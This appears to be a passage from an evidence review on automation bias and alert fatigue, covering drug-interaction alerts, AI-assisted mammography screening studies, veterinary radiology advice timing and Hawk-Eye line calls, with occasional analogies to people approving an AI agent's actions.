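The best evidence that useless alerts distract clinicians from useful ones comes from a study described by Ancker and colleagues, in which expert reviewers judged which interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin clinicians had been wrong to override. The only factor associated with wrong overrides was the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time. This supports removing noncritical alerts that appear alongside a serious one, but it is weaker evidence that clinicians would be more careful if they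 saw fewer alerts over a whole week.

Removing alerts also changes what doctors can infer when no alert appears. Bayview stopped showing alerts for intermediate interactions, so a doctor who still took the absence of an alert as clearance would be wrong more often. The hospital announced the change by email. Doctors had rarely accepted the old alerts, so little may have been lost. But after the change they withdrew 223 fewer orders in response to single interaction alerts than in the previous five months, and nobody checked how many of those patients would have been better off with the alerts in place.

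### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital can make serious alerts stand out without removing the others. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital where the system ranked alerts by severity, and 34% at the hospital where it didn't. People rarely agree with alerts every time, so the first system may have prevented clinicians from overriding the most severe ones. If so, the gap reflects the system having the final say, not clinicians reading the alerts more carefully.

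A recent hospital study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, reports results for three ranks of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The ranks differ both in how serious the problem is and in how difficult the system makes it to proceed, so we can't tell how much the label itself contributes to the result. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts but were nearly worthless as a check, since prescribers went ahead in 51,629 of 52,146 cases.

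Making an alert hard to override can also cause problems. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, describe a trial of an alert that made it very hard to order warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, others came off warfarin by mistake, and the researchers ended the trial early. Stopping an action in medicine can be unsafe, whereas delaying a database migration usually does no harm.

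Randomized trials would give stronger evidence than comparisons of this kind. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for one, in which intensive care units switch at different, randomly chosen times to interaction alerts tailored to their patients. Bell and colleagues report that the alerts reduced high-risk drug combinations and shortened stays in intensive care. This is good evidence for choosing alerts well, but it doesn't show that doctors read each one more carefully, because an alert that fits the patient is also more likely to be right.

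Overall, alerts seem to change what doctors prescribe. Bell and colleagues found a benefit in 58 of 69 studies, but the share was lower among randomized trials (eight of 13) than among studies with weaker designs (50 of 56). The evidence that patients benefit is weaker. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. It found that interaction alerts had a modest effect on prescribing, but it found no reliable reduction in the harm they were meant to prevent. The estimated odds of an adverse interaction fell by 14%, with a 95% interval from a 44% fall to a 34% rise.

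### During ordering or at signing

Alerts can appear at three points in prescribing. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* describes systems that show them when the doctor selects a drug. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study saw them after entering the order. At Bayview, they appeared at the end, when the doctor signed everything at once.

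An early alert appears while the doctor is still thinking about that drug and can easily change course. By the time they sign, doctors have made all the decisions and want to finish. Bayview's design made this worse by putting every interaction, allergy and duplicate alert for an order in one window, in the same font and color, with a single button to override them all. Some orders raised 18 or more alerts. A doctor who dismissed a pointless duplicate alert could dismiss a severe interaction with the same click. Codex's request to approve several commands as one line of code has a similar weakness.

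An alert can also come too early. Doctors in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal," and the alert was about something else. The order in which people work can also trigger an unnecessary alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that warns doctors when nobody has verified a new patient's usual medicines. It fires when a doctor starts on the medicine list before the pharmacist has finished, so it reports a problem that the pharmacist is already solving.

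Showing an alert while the person is still deciding makes sense, then, but the evidence for it is thin. None of these studies compared alerts during ordering with the same alerts at signing, and the students and the Bayview doctors differed in too many other ways for us to learn anything about timing from their acceptance rates.

### The pharmacist as a later check

The pharmacist sees the order after both the doctor and the software, and so can review the doctor's decision to override an alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined these reviews at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. The software raised 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, and doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides that they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. About 2.5%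 of the reviewed overrides therefore led to an accepted recommendation.

That could mean the doctors were nearly always right. Half of the alerts concerned one pair of blood-thinning treatments, and many alerts were false because the software looked for overlapping drugs over too long a period or ignored the patient's test results. It could also mean that pharmacists had grown used to the same false alerts and let too much through. In either case, it is encouraging that doctors who had overridden nearly nine alerts in ten took the pharmacist's advice about four times in five, perhaps because the pharmacist had already discarded the false alerts and could explain what was wrong with the order.

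Reviewing overrides can't catch a danger that the software missed, because there was no alert to override. Pharmacists have to catch it during their ordinary verification of orders that arrived without an alert, and a pharmacist who trusts the software would probably check those orders less carefully. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on medication safety, warns of this, but the hospital figures don't test for it because they include no pharmacists who worked without the software. A fair test would give two groups of pharmacists the same orders, with the same planted errors and no alerts, and tell only one group that software had already screened them.

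## Breast screening with software before and after the radiologist

A study of German breast screening, known as PRAIM, comes close to the comparison that is missing for pharmacists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which cover 461,818 women, 12 screening sites and 119 radiologists. Software rated every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but it was supposed to influence only the radiologists who chose to use a particular viewer. The study is also useful because the software marks some examinations as normal before a radiologist reads them and can flag others as suspicious after the radiologist has found nothing.

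### A tag before reading and an alert afterwards

Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman, which means inviting her back for more tests. The software, made by the German company Vara, adds a step before each reading and another after it:

1. If an examination looks highly unsuspicious, the software tags it "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It tagged 57% of all examinations.
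2. The radiologist reads the images without any marks on them.
3. If the radiologist finds nothing but the software has rated the examination highly suspicious, an alert appears and shows the suspicious region. The radiologist looks again and accepts or rejects the suggestion.

The tag appears before the radiologist's judgment (machine-first), and the safety-net alert appears after it (human-first). About 1.5% of examinations scored high enough to trigger the safety net. For the remaining 40% or so, the software shows neither a tag nor an alert.

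PRAIM counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists submitted the report through Vara's viewer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with support and 38.3 without, so they did not find more cancers by recalling more women.

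Some of the extra cancers may not have needed to be found. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which is not a reliable difference.

PRAIM was not randomized, but the Swedish MASAI trial was, and its results were similar. In MASAI, software assigned each examination to one radiologist or two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women while the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76). Using software first to decide how much human attention each case gets therefore did no visible harm and probably helped.

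### What the safety net caught

In the AI-supported group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for the safety net. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, after the radiologist had found nothing. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Of the women recalled this way, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the group.

The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of the gain in detection. The other radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would otherwise have been missed.

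Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, while clinicians accept about a fifth of drug interaction alerts. This may be partly because the screening alerts were rare, at about one for every 117 women. They also appeared only when the software disagreed with a decision the radiologist had just made, so radiologists never had to dismiss alerts about something they had already noticed.

The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations, 30 seconds for examinations without a tag and 16 seconds for those tagged normal. Safety-net examinations were probably harder to read, and their time includes the second look. Still, a median of 99 seconds does not suggest that radiologists were dismissing the alerts without considering them.

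Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer. It is also unclear whether knowing about the safety net made radiologists search less carefully at first, as it did for people in the eye-tracking study that Kunar cites. PRAIM recorded reading times only in Vara's viewer, so it has no times from other viewers for comparison.

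### Examinations tagged normal

Reading a normal-tagged examination in 16 seconds might be careless, or it might be a sensible response to an easy image. The results are a better test of this than reading time. Because the software rated examinations in both groups, we can compare the results for those it judged normal when the radiologist's viewer showed the tag and when it didn't.

| Examinations the software judged normal | Tag shown | Tag hidden |
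|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsies | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found 20 cancers with the tag, but would have found 36 at the rate they found them without it. These counts don't show that automation bias was the cause, because radiologists who trusted the tag should also have recalled fewer women, and recalls were slightly more common with it. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may help to prevent unnecessary recalls, but the counts don't show that either.

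There were too few cancers to settle whether the tag made a difference. If it made none, the 45 cancers would still split at least this unevenly by chance about 6% of the time.

A bigger problem is that radiologists chose which viewer to use when the tag was already visible in the worklist. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, because it could enlarge all four images at once and made it easier to share annotations at the consensus conference. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a normal-tagged examination had the same reasons to switch. If the other radiologist wasn't using Vara's viewer either, a cancer found that way would count as found with the tag hidden, even though the radiologist had seen the tag.

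Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main comparison for the software's verdict and for which radiologists read the images, but the counts in the table are unadjusted. The two groups of women also differed. For example, 36% of the AI-supported group had dense breasts, which make the images harder to read, compared with 31% of the other group. Neither count includes cancers that everybody missed.

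The normal tag could have affected radiologists even if they didn't trust it. Vara's viewer has a tab that shows normal-tagged examinations one after another, and radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 examinations that the software judged normal, compared with one in 160 overall. Seeing cancer so rarely in these examinations could have made radiologists more likely to miss it, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

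Even if the normal tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if the software had filtered out the normal-tagged examinations so that nobody read them, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI-supported group, human reading produced one cancer diagnosis for every 95 women recalled.

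### Second readers who corrected the software

In Strasbourg, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*). On each mammogram, the second reader saw boxes that a first reader had drawn around anything suspicious. The researchers randomized whether the first reader was a commercial AI system or one of five other radiologists, so second readers could not choose when to use AI. In half of the cases, the second reader knew which it was. Second readers could keep, delete or add boxes, and their decision was final.

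The researchers set the software to find about as many cancers as the human first readers. It found 83.6% and they found 84.3%, but it correctly cleared only 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. Its own accuracy was 74.0%, and theirs averaged 84.5%. (The abstract gives 80.8% for the software, but in the results that is the final accuracy after a second reader had checked its work.)

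Second readers improved on the software's readings much more than on their colleagues'. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.8% when the software read first, but only from 84.5% to 85.0% when a person did. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the software read first. This didn't make up for the software's less accurate first readings, so final accuracy was still lower with the software first.

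The following counts combine human and AI first readers, and each breast counts separately.

| First reader's result | Number | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Cancer correctly marked | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Healthy breast correctly cleared | 998 | 55 (6%) |

Nearly all the corrections were of false alarms. Second readers dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all of them marked by the software rather than by a colleague. These dismissals are enough to explain why the final decisions caught 85.2% of cancers when the software read first and 90.7% when a person did. The second readers seem to have been more skeptical of the software in general, which helped them reject its false alarms but also led them to dismiss cancers it had marked correctly.

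Some of the software's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. The comparison of odds treats all errors alike, so it can't fully separate the effect of closer scrutiny from the effect of easier errors.

Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was an AI system or a human, and in 13.6% when they didn't, so knowing seemed to help. The abstract attributes the difference to knowing that the first reader was an AI system, but the results combine cases where the researchers revealed an AI reader with cases where they revealed a human one. People may be more willing to overrule either kind of reader when they know which kind it is.

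These rates probably don't apply to ordinary screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. At a realistic cancer rate, the readers would have recalled 208 women per 1,000 with the software first and 168 with a person first, several times the rate in PRAIM.

### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

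| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

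The table exaggerates the harm done by wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with no suggestion. Right suggestions presumably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Even so, a radiologist who picked the right grade about 80% of the time with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones was clearly relying on them.

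Other radiologists have followed bad advice less often. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers changed their decisions to match deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

### A reading list full of cancers

The Strasbourg and Dratsch experiments used sets of mammograms that differed greatly from those in ordinary screening. A Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), shows how much that can matter. It used old screening mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists read them in pairs with a consensus discussion, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. Nobody told them how common cancer was in the set.

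| Who read the mammograms | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in routine screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists caught far more of the cancers than the original radiologists had, but also raised far more false alarms. The researchers think the study radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became more willing to report one. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups were different people and the original radiologists also had earlier images and patient histories, but the gap fits the low-prevalence effect in reverse.

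With AI support, the study radiologists moved back towards the software's balance between misses and false alarms, which the researchers had matched to ordinary screening. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught without AI and caught 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also cleared 71 more healthy women. Their overall accuracy on this set rose from 74% to 80%, though the software alone reached 82%. Average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

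Between the two sessions, the radiologists withdrew 168 suspicions in their individual readings and added only six. About a third of the withdrawn suspicions were real cancers. The radiologists were most likely to withdraw a suspicion they had rated as mild, and seldom withdrew one when they had seen several signs of cancer.

The unaided session always came first, so practice could have led the radiologists to raise fewer false alarms. But ordinary inconsistency between sessions can't explain the pattern, because it would have produced changes in both directions.

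Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish a shift in how much evidence a reader wants from an increase in mistakes of every kind. A shift can be useful, for example if it makes readers more alert when screening a high-risk group. Whether it helps depends on where the designers set the software's threshold. Reviewers of an AI agent's actions might similarly learn that little is worth blocking if a classifier rarely blocks actions, to avoid interrupting people.

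### Why the results differ

Radiologists in Strasbourg resisted many of the software's mistakes, while those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment followed most of them. One likely reason is that the two groups had learned different things about the software's accuracy. The Strasbourg readers had practiced on ten cases and read a one-page summary of how well the software performed and where it usually failed. The software then marked many healthy breasts, which confirmed their doubts. Dratsch and colleagues' readers first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. This fits the pattern in factory inspection, where people judged a partner's reliability by its record. But neither experiment varied what readers knew about accuracy, so this explanation remains untested.

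Telling people that software made a judgment explains less. Disclosure seemed to help in Strasbourg, but the readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study all believed the suggestions came from an AI system and followed them anyway. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert. Disclosure may help only if people also know what kinds of mistakes the software makes.

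The type of mistake probably matters too. A false alarm gives the reader something specific to inspect, such as a box around a harmless calcium deposit, but the reader has to search the whole image again to catch a mistaken clearance.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared how the software's missed cancers and false alarms affected readers. They tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers who read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with it. On 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 healthy cases with false alarms, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second when the software had missed a cancer, 0.44 compared with 0.47.

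That difference in gaze is far too small to fully explain the fall in the catch rate. As on the circuit boards, readers may have looked at a cancer without recognizing it. Or they may have noticed it but decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that gaze didn't change when the software was right.

An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why false alarms, oddly, made readers better at clearing healthy women. The software put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had reported something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. The analysis counted the marks as false alarms, but a score as low as 10% may have reassured readers who were already worried about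 that spot.

Marks also draw attention away from unmarked areas. In a Dutch study reported in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast. They were better at finding cancer overall, which is the usual result when the software is mostly right.

The difference between alarms and clearances doesn't fully explain the results. Some of the wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study were too high, and inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow those. Radiologists may be less certain when choosing between neighboring grades than when deciding whether a box contains anything suspicious.

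For an agent's gate, mistaken clearances are the dangerous errors. PRAIM's safety net avoids part of the problem by alerting radiologists only after they have made a provisional decision. The absence of an alert therefore comes too late to affect the reading, though radiologists may still come to count on being alerted. The "normal" tag is a clearance that appears before the reading, and its record is more doubtful than the safety net's.

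### Correct alarms that people overrule

People who are good at rejecting false alarms may also reject true ones. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, software and two radiologists read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a consensus discussion settled any case that one of them had flagged. The discussions recalled 14.2% of women flagged only by a radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the software, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Of the women recalled because of the software, 22% had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled because of a radiologist.

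Those last two percentages partly reflect how selective the discussions were, since recalling women for only the most worrying of the software's flags would raise the share found to have cancer. Counting cancers per flag avoids this problem. A thousand flags from the software alone led to about ten cancer diagnoses (1,000 × 0.046 × 0.22), and a thousand from a radiologist alone led to about five. The software's flags were therefore more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, even though the discussions recalled women for them only a third as often.

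British readers were similarly critical of an AI second reader. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took records from 50,000 women at two screening centers and replaced the original second reader with Google's software. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the resulting cases, which is a form of escalation.

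The arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms, or 74%. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had also missed 80 of these cancers, which were found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one. Before arbitration, one reader and the software together had flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between rounds, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 9% and 6%. Human review of the software's alarms removed most of its chance to find these cancers early.

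Some of the 93 decisions were reasonable. For 84 of the women, the researchers knew where the cancer was, and in 36 of those cases the software had marked the wrong place. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. Most of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones but the software could not. A person who overrules software may have information the software lacks, as a developer often does about an agent's task.

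The overall result was still acceptable. One reader with the software caught 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two readers, counting cancers that appeared up to about three years later. The software also cut reading time by an estimated 40%, even though more cases went to arbitration.

### When both readers are people

Radiologists also influence each other, which helps separate the effects of order from those of software. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women screened in England. For about a third of them, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

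When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had found nothing, the second reader wanted to recall 2.3% of women whether or not the decision was visible.

So second readers were somewhat persuaded by a colleague's alarm but not by a colleague's clearance, the reverse of what Taib and colleagues found with software. One reason may be that first readers clear about 95% of women, so another clearance gives the second reader little information. Readers may also think software is less likely than a colleague to miss something. Nobody has compared how readers in screening respond to the same clearance from software and from a colleague.

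The first reader's influence on the second seems to depend on which of them has more experience. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analyzed 83,265 examinations from the north east of Scotland, where second readers could choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. This is consistent with deference, but the records don't show who looked, and two readers may agree for other reasons. Agreement had no measurable link with how many cancers the pairs found.

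Cooper and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference in cancer detection between second readers who could see the first reader's decision and those who could not. Slightly fewer women were recalled when the decision was hidden (3.96% compared with 4.16%), perhaps because more disagreements went to arbitration. At least part of this gap came from differences between screening centers. First readers also recalled fewer women at centers where the second reader was blind, even though they made their decisions before the second reader did.

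A blind check may matter more when nobody arbitrates. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study without arbitration in which blind double reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for open double reading. Blind reading also led to more biopsies of women who did not have cancer.

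## People who decide before the machine: veterinary radiologists and tennis umpires

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether radiologists reading X-rays of dogs were affected differently by the same advice when it came before or after their own decision. None of the screening studies made this comparison. Some of the radiologists saw the software's output along with the image, while others had to record their own answers before the output appeared.

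In 2006, players at top professional tennis tournaments began to challenge umpires' calls and have them settled by an electronic system called Hawk-Eye. Like the radiologists, the umpires decided before the machine, but they had to accept Hawk-Eye's ruling, while the radiologists could keep their first answer after seeing the software's.

### X-rays of dogs

The 19 radiologists worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each read 40 X-rays and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present, making 1,320 judgments per person. The software gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles from the start. The other eight read the X-ray first, clicked a button to reveal them, and could then change their answers.

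The researchers judged accuracy against the earlier opinions of 10 to 13 experts, counting a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it. By this standard, 7% of the findings were present, while the software flagged 11%. The researchers chose many of the images because the experts had disagreed on them, so a "wrong" answer may be only a minority opinion.

| | Advice shown at once | Advice shown after a provisional decision |
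|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 8 |
| Reported a finding that the software flagged | 71% | 65% |
| The same, critical findings only | 67% | 65% |
| The same, non-critical findings only | 76% | 65% |
| Reported a finding that the software did not flag | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy on all findings (software alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the software was right | 96% | 94% |
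| Accuracy on clearer findings when the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the software useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who decided first followed the flags less often, 65% of the time compared with 71%. This is weak evidence because the study had so few people. The p-value was 0.07, which counts as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05.

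The 60% cutoff provides better evidence. A finding that scores 61% should look much like one that scores 59%, but only the 61% finding gets a triangle. When radiologists saw the advice at once, they reported 20% of findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. When they decided first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The larger jump with immediate advice suggests that the triangle itself influenced radiologists who saw it before deciding.

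Radiologists who saw the software's advice early were slightly more accurate when it was right and slightly less accurate when it was wrong, but these differences are small enough to be chance. The table's figures for this comparison cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree. If the differences are real, deciding first lowers accuracy by two points when the software is right and raises it by four when it is wrong, so it would improve accuracy overall only if the software were wrong more than a third of the time. This software was wrong on 6% of all findings. However, accuracy counts a missed finding and a false alarm as equally bad, and when the software was right, radiologists who saw its advice early missed slightly more of the findings that were present (11% compared with 8%).

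The order made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed flags on critical findings, which need immediate care. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into these findings, though they did this analysis only after seeing the main results. People who approve an agent's actions might likewise judge the most dangerous ones for themselves regardless of the order, at least when the danger is clear from the command.

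### Keeping the first answer

The eight radiologists who had decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments after seeing the software's output. But they had already agreed with the software on all but about 1,230 judgments, so it is fairer to count only those. They changed their minds on about 5% of them.

The published error rates imply that when these radiologists still disagreed with the software, the software was right about two-thirds of the time. The radiologists were wrong on 10% of all findings and the software on 6%, and in the end they disagreed on 11%. Each finding was a yes-or-no question, so one of them had to be right in every disagreement. Committing people to an answer makes them resist good advice as well as bad.

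The cost was not the same for both kinds of advice. The following estimates come from rounded percentages, so they are approximate:

- The software flagged about 450 findings that a radiologist had marked as absent. Radiologists accepted 47 of these flags, or one in ten. At most about a third of the flags they rejected were right.
- Radiologists had reported about 770 findings that the software did not flag. They withdrew 18. At least four-fifths of the reports they kept were wrong, by the experts' majority view.

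Most of the good advice they ignored would therefore have corrected a false alarm. For someone reviewing an agent's actions, the equivalent mistake is refusing a harmless action, which usually does less harm than approving a dangerous one. The flags they rejected correspond to warnings shown after a reviewer has approved an action, and most of those flags were false.

That may be why these radiologists accepted so few flags, while those in the German screening program accepted 48% of safety-net alerts. The German alerts were rare, but the veterinary software raised three or four flags on an average image, and only about half were right. One participant complained that with a false flag "it's an extra step to 'ignore' it."

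Fogliato and colleagues also think people dislike reopening a task they have just finished. They cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though the reversal led to a better outcome. The radiologists who decided first often spent little time on the software's output, which helps explain why the extra step didn't slow them down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though times varied so much between individuals that the study could easily have missed a difference.

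Early advice also seems to have made radiologists more willing to doubt themselves. When they reported a finding that the software had not flagged, those who saw the advice immediately wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who decided first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Some participants never asked for a second opinion, so a few of the others could account for much of this difference.

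Fogliato and colleagues suggest keeping the early advice but requiring radiologists to give a written reason, or get a second opinion, before they go against the software on a critical finding. They mention a child welfare hotline where staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call about a child the software rates as high-risk. Neither approach relies on the radiologist or hotline worker changing their mind.

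The radiologists had only one image of each animal and no medical history, and no treatment depended on their answers. They might have examined the flags or the images more carefully if a dog's health had been at stake.

### Non-experts who answer first

People without special training seem easier to sway. In the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, mentioned in the first section, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They gave a provisional answer before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

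| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that make people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three designs more than tripled the success rate on questions where the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Their overall scores were about the same as those of people who saw the suggestion immediately, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. The veterinary study found the same trade-off.

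Results for the three designs did not differ reliably from each other. A provisional answer may therefore work no better than a 30-second wait, although the experiment may have been too small to show a difference. A delay would be easier to add to a permission prompt, but a provisional answer leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the software's verdict.

Other experiments found smaller effects or none. Green and Chen tested the order with predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants, and according to Fogliato and colleagues, asking for a provisional prediction improved accuracy only marginally. Fogliato and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Fogliato that found no difference between the two orders in accuracy or in how much the advice influenced people.

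In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) cite the veterinary study and one other as evidence that experts who decide first underuse software that is more accurate than they are. But no experiment described here gave experts and non-experts the same task. Developers know their own projects, so they may behave more like the radiologists, at least when they think about a command before approving it. When they approve a prompt without reading it, they have less of an opinion to defend.

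### When Hawk-Eye can overrule the umpire

Hawk-Eye uses cameras around the court to track the ball and estimate where it landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. When a player challenged a call, Hawk-Eye's estimate was final. Players had a limited number of challenges in each match and lost one only if the original call was right. Hawk-Eye had recorded matches at some tournaments before players could challenge calls there, so *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) could compare the calls umpires made when they could be overruled with those they made when they could not.

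They studied 698 men's matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 of them without challenges. The data include where each ball bounced and who won the point but not what the umpire called, so the researchers inferred the calls. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, for example, the umpire must have wrongly called it in. They used separate records of challenges to recover the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned.

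The table gives the results for balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, per 100 calls.

| | Without challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, umpire called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Ball was in, umpire called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All wrong initial calls | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Wrong calls that Hawk-Eye corrected | | 3.4 |
| Wrong calls that stood | 13.9 | 9.0 |

Umpires made slightly fewer mistakes when players could challenge their calls. After adjustment for the difficulty of the calls and the type of match, the drop was 1.1 mistakes per 100 calls, which could be due to chance. There is no sign that umpires generally took less care because Hawk-Eye might correct them. First inspectors who expected a colleague to check their work did not take less care either.

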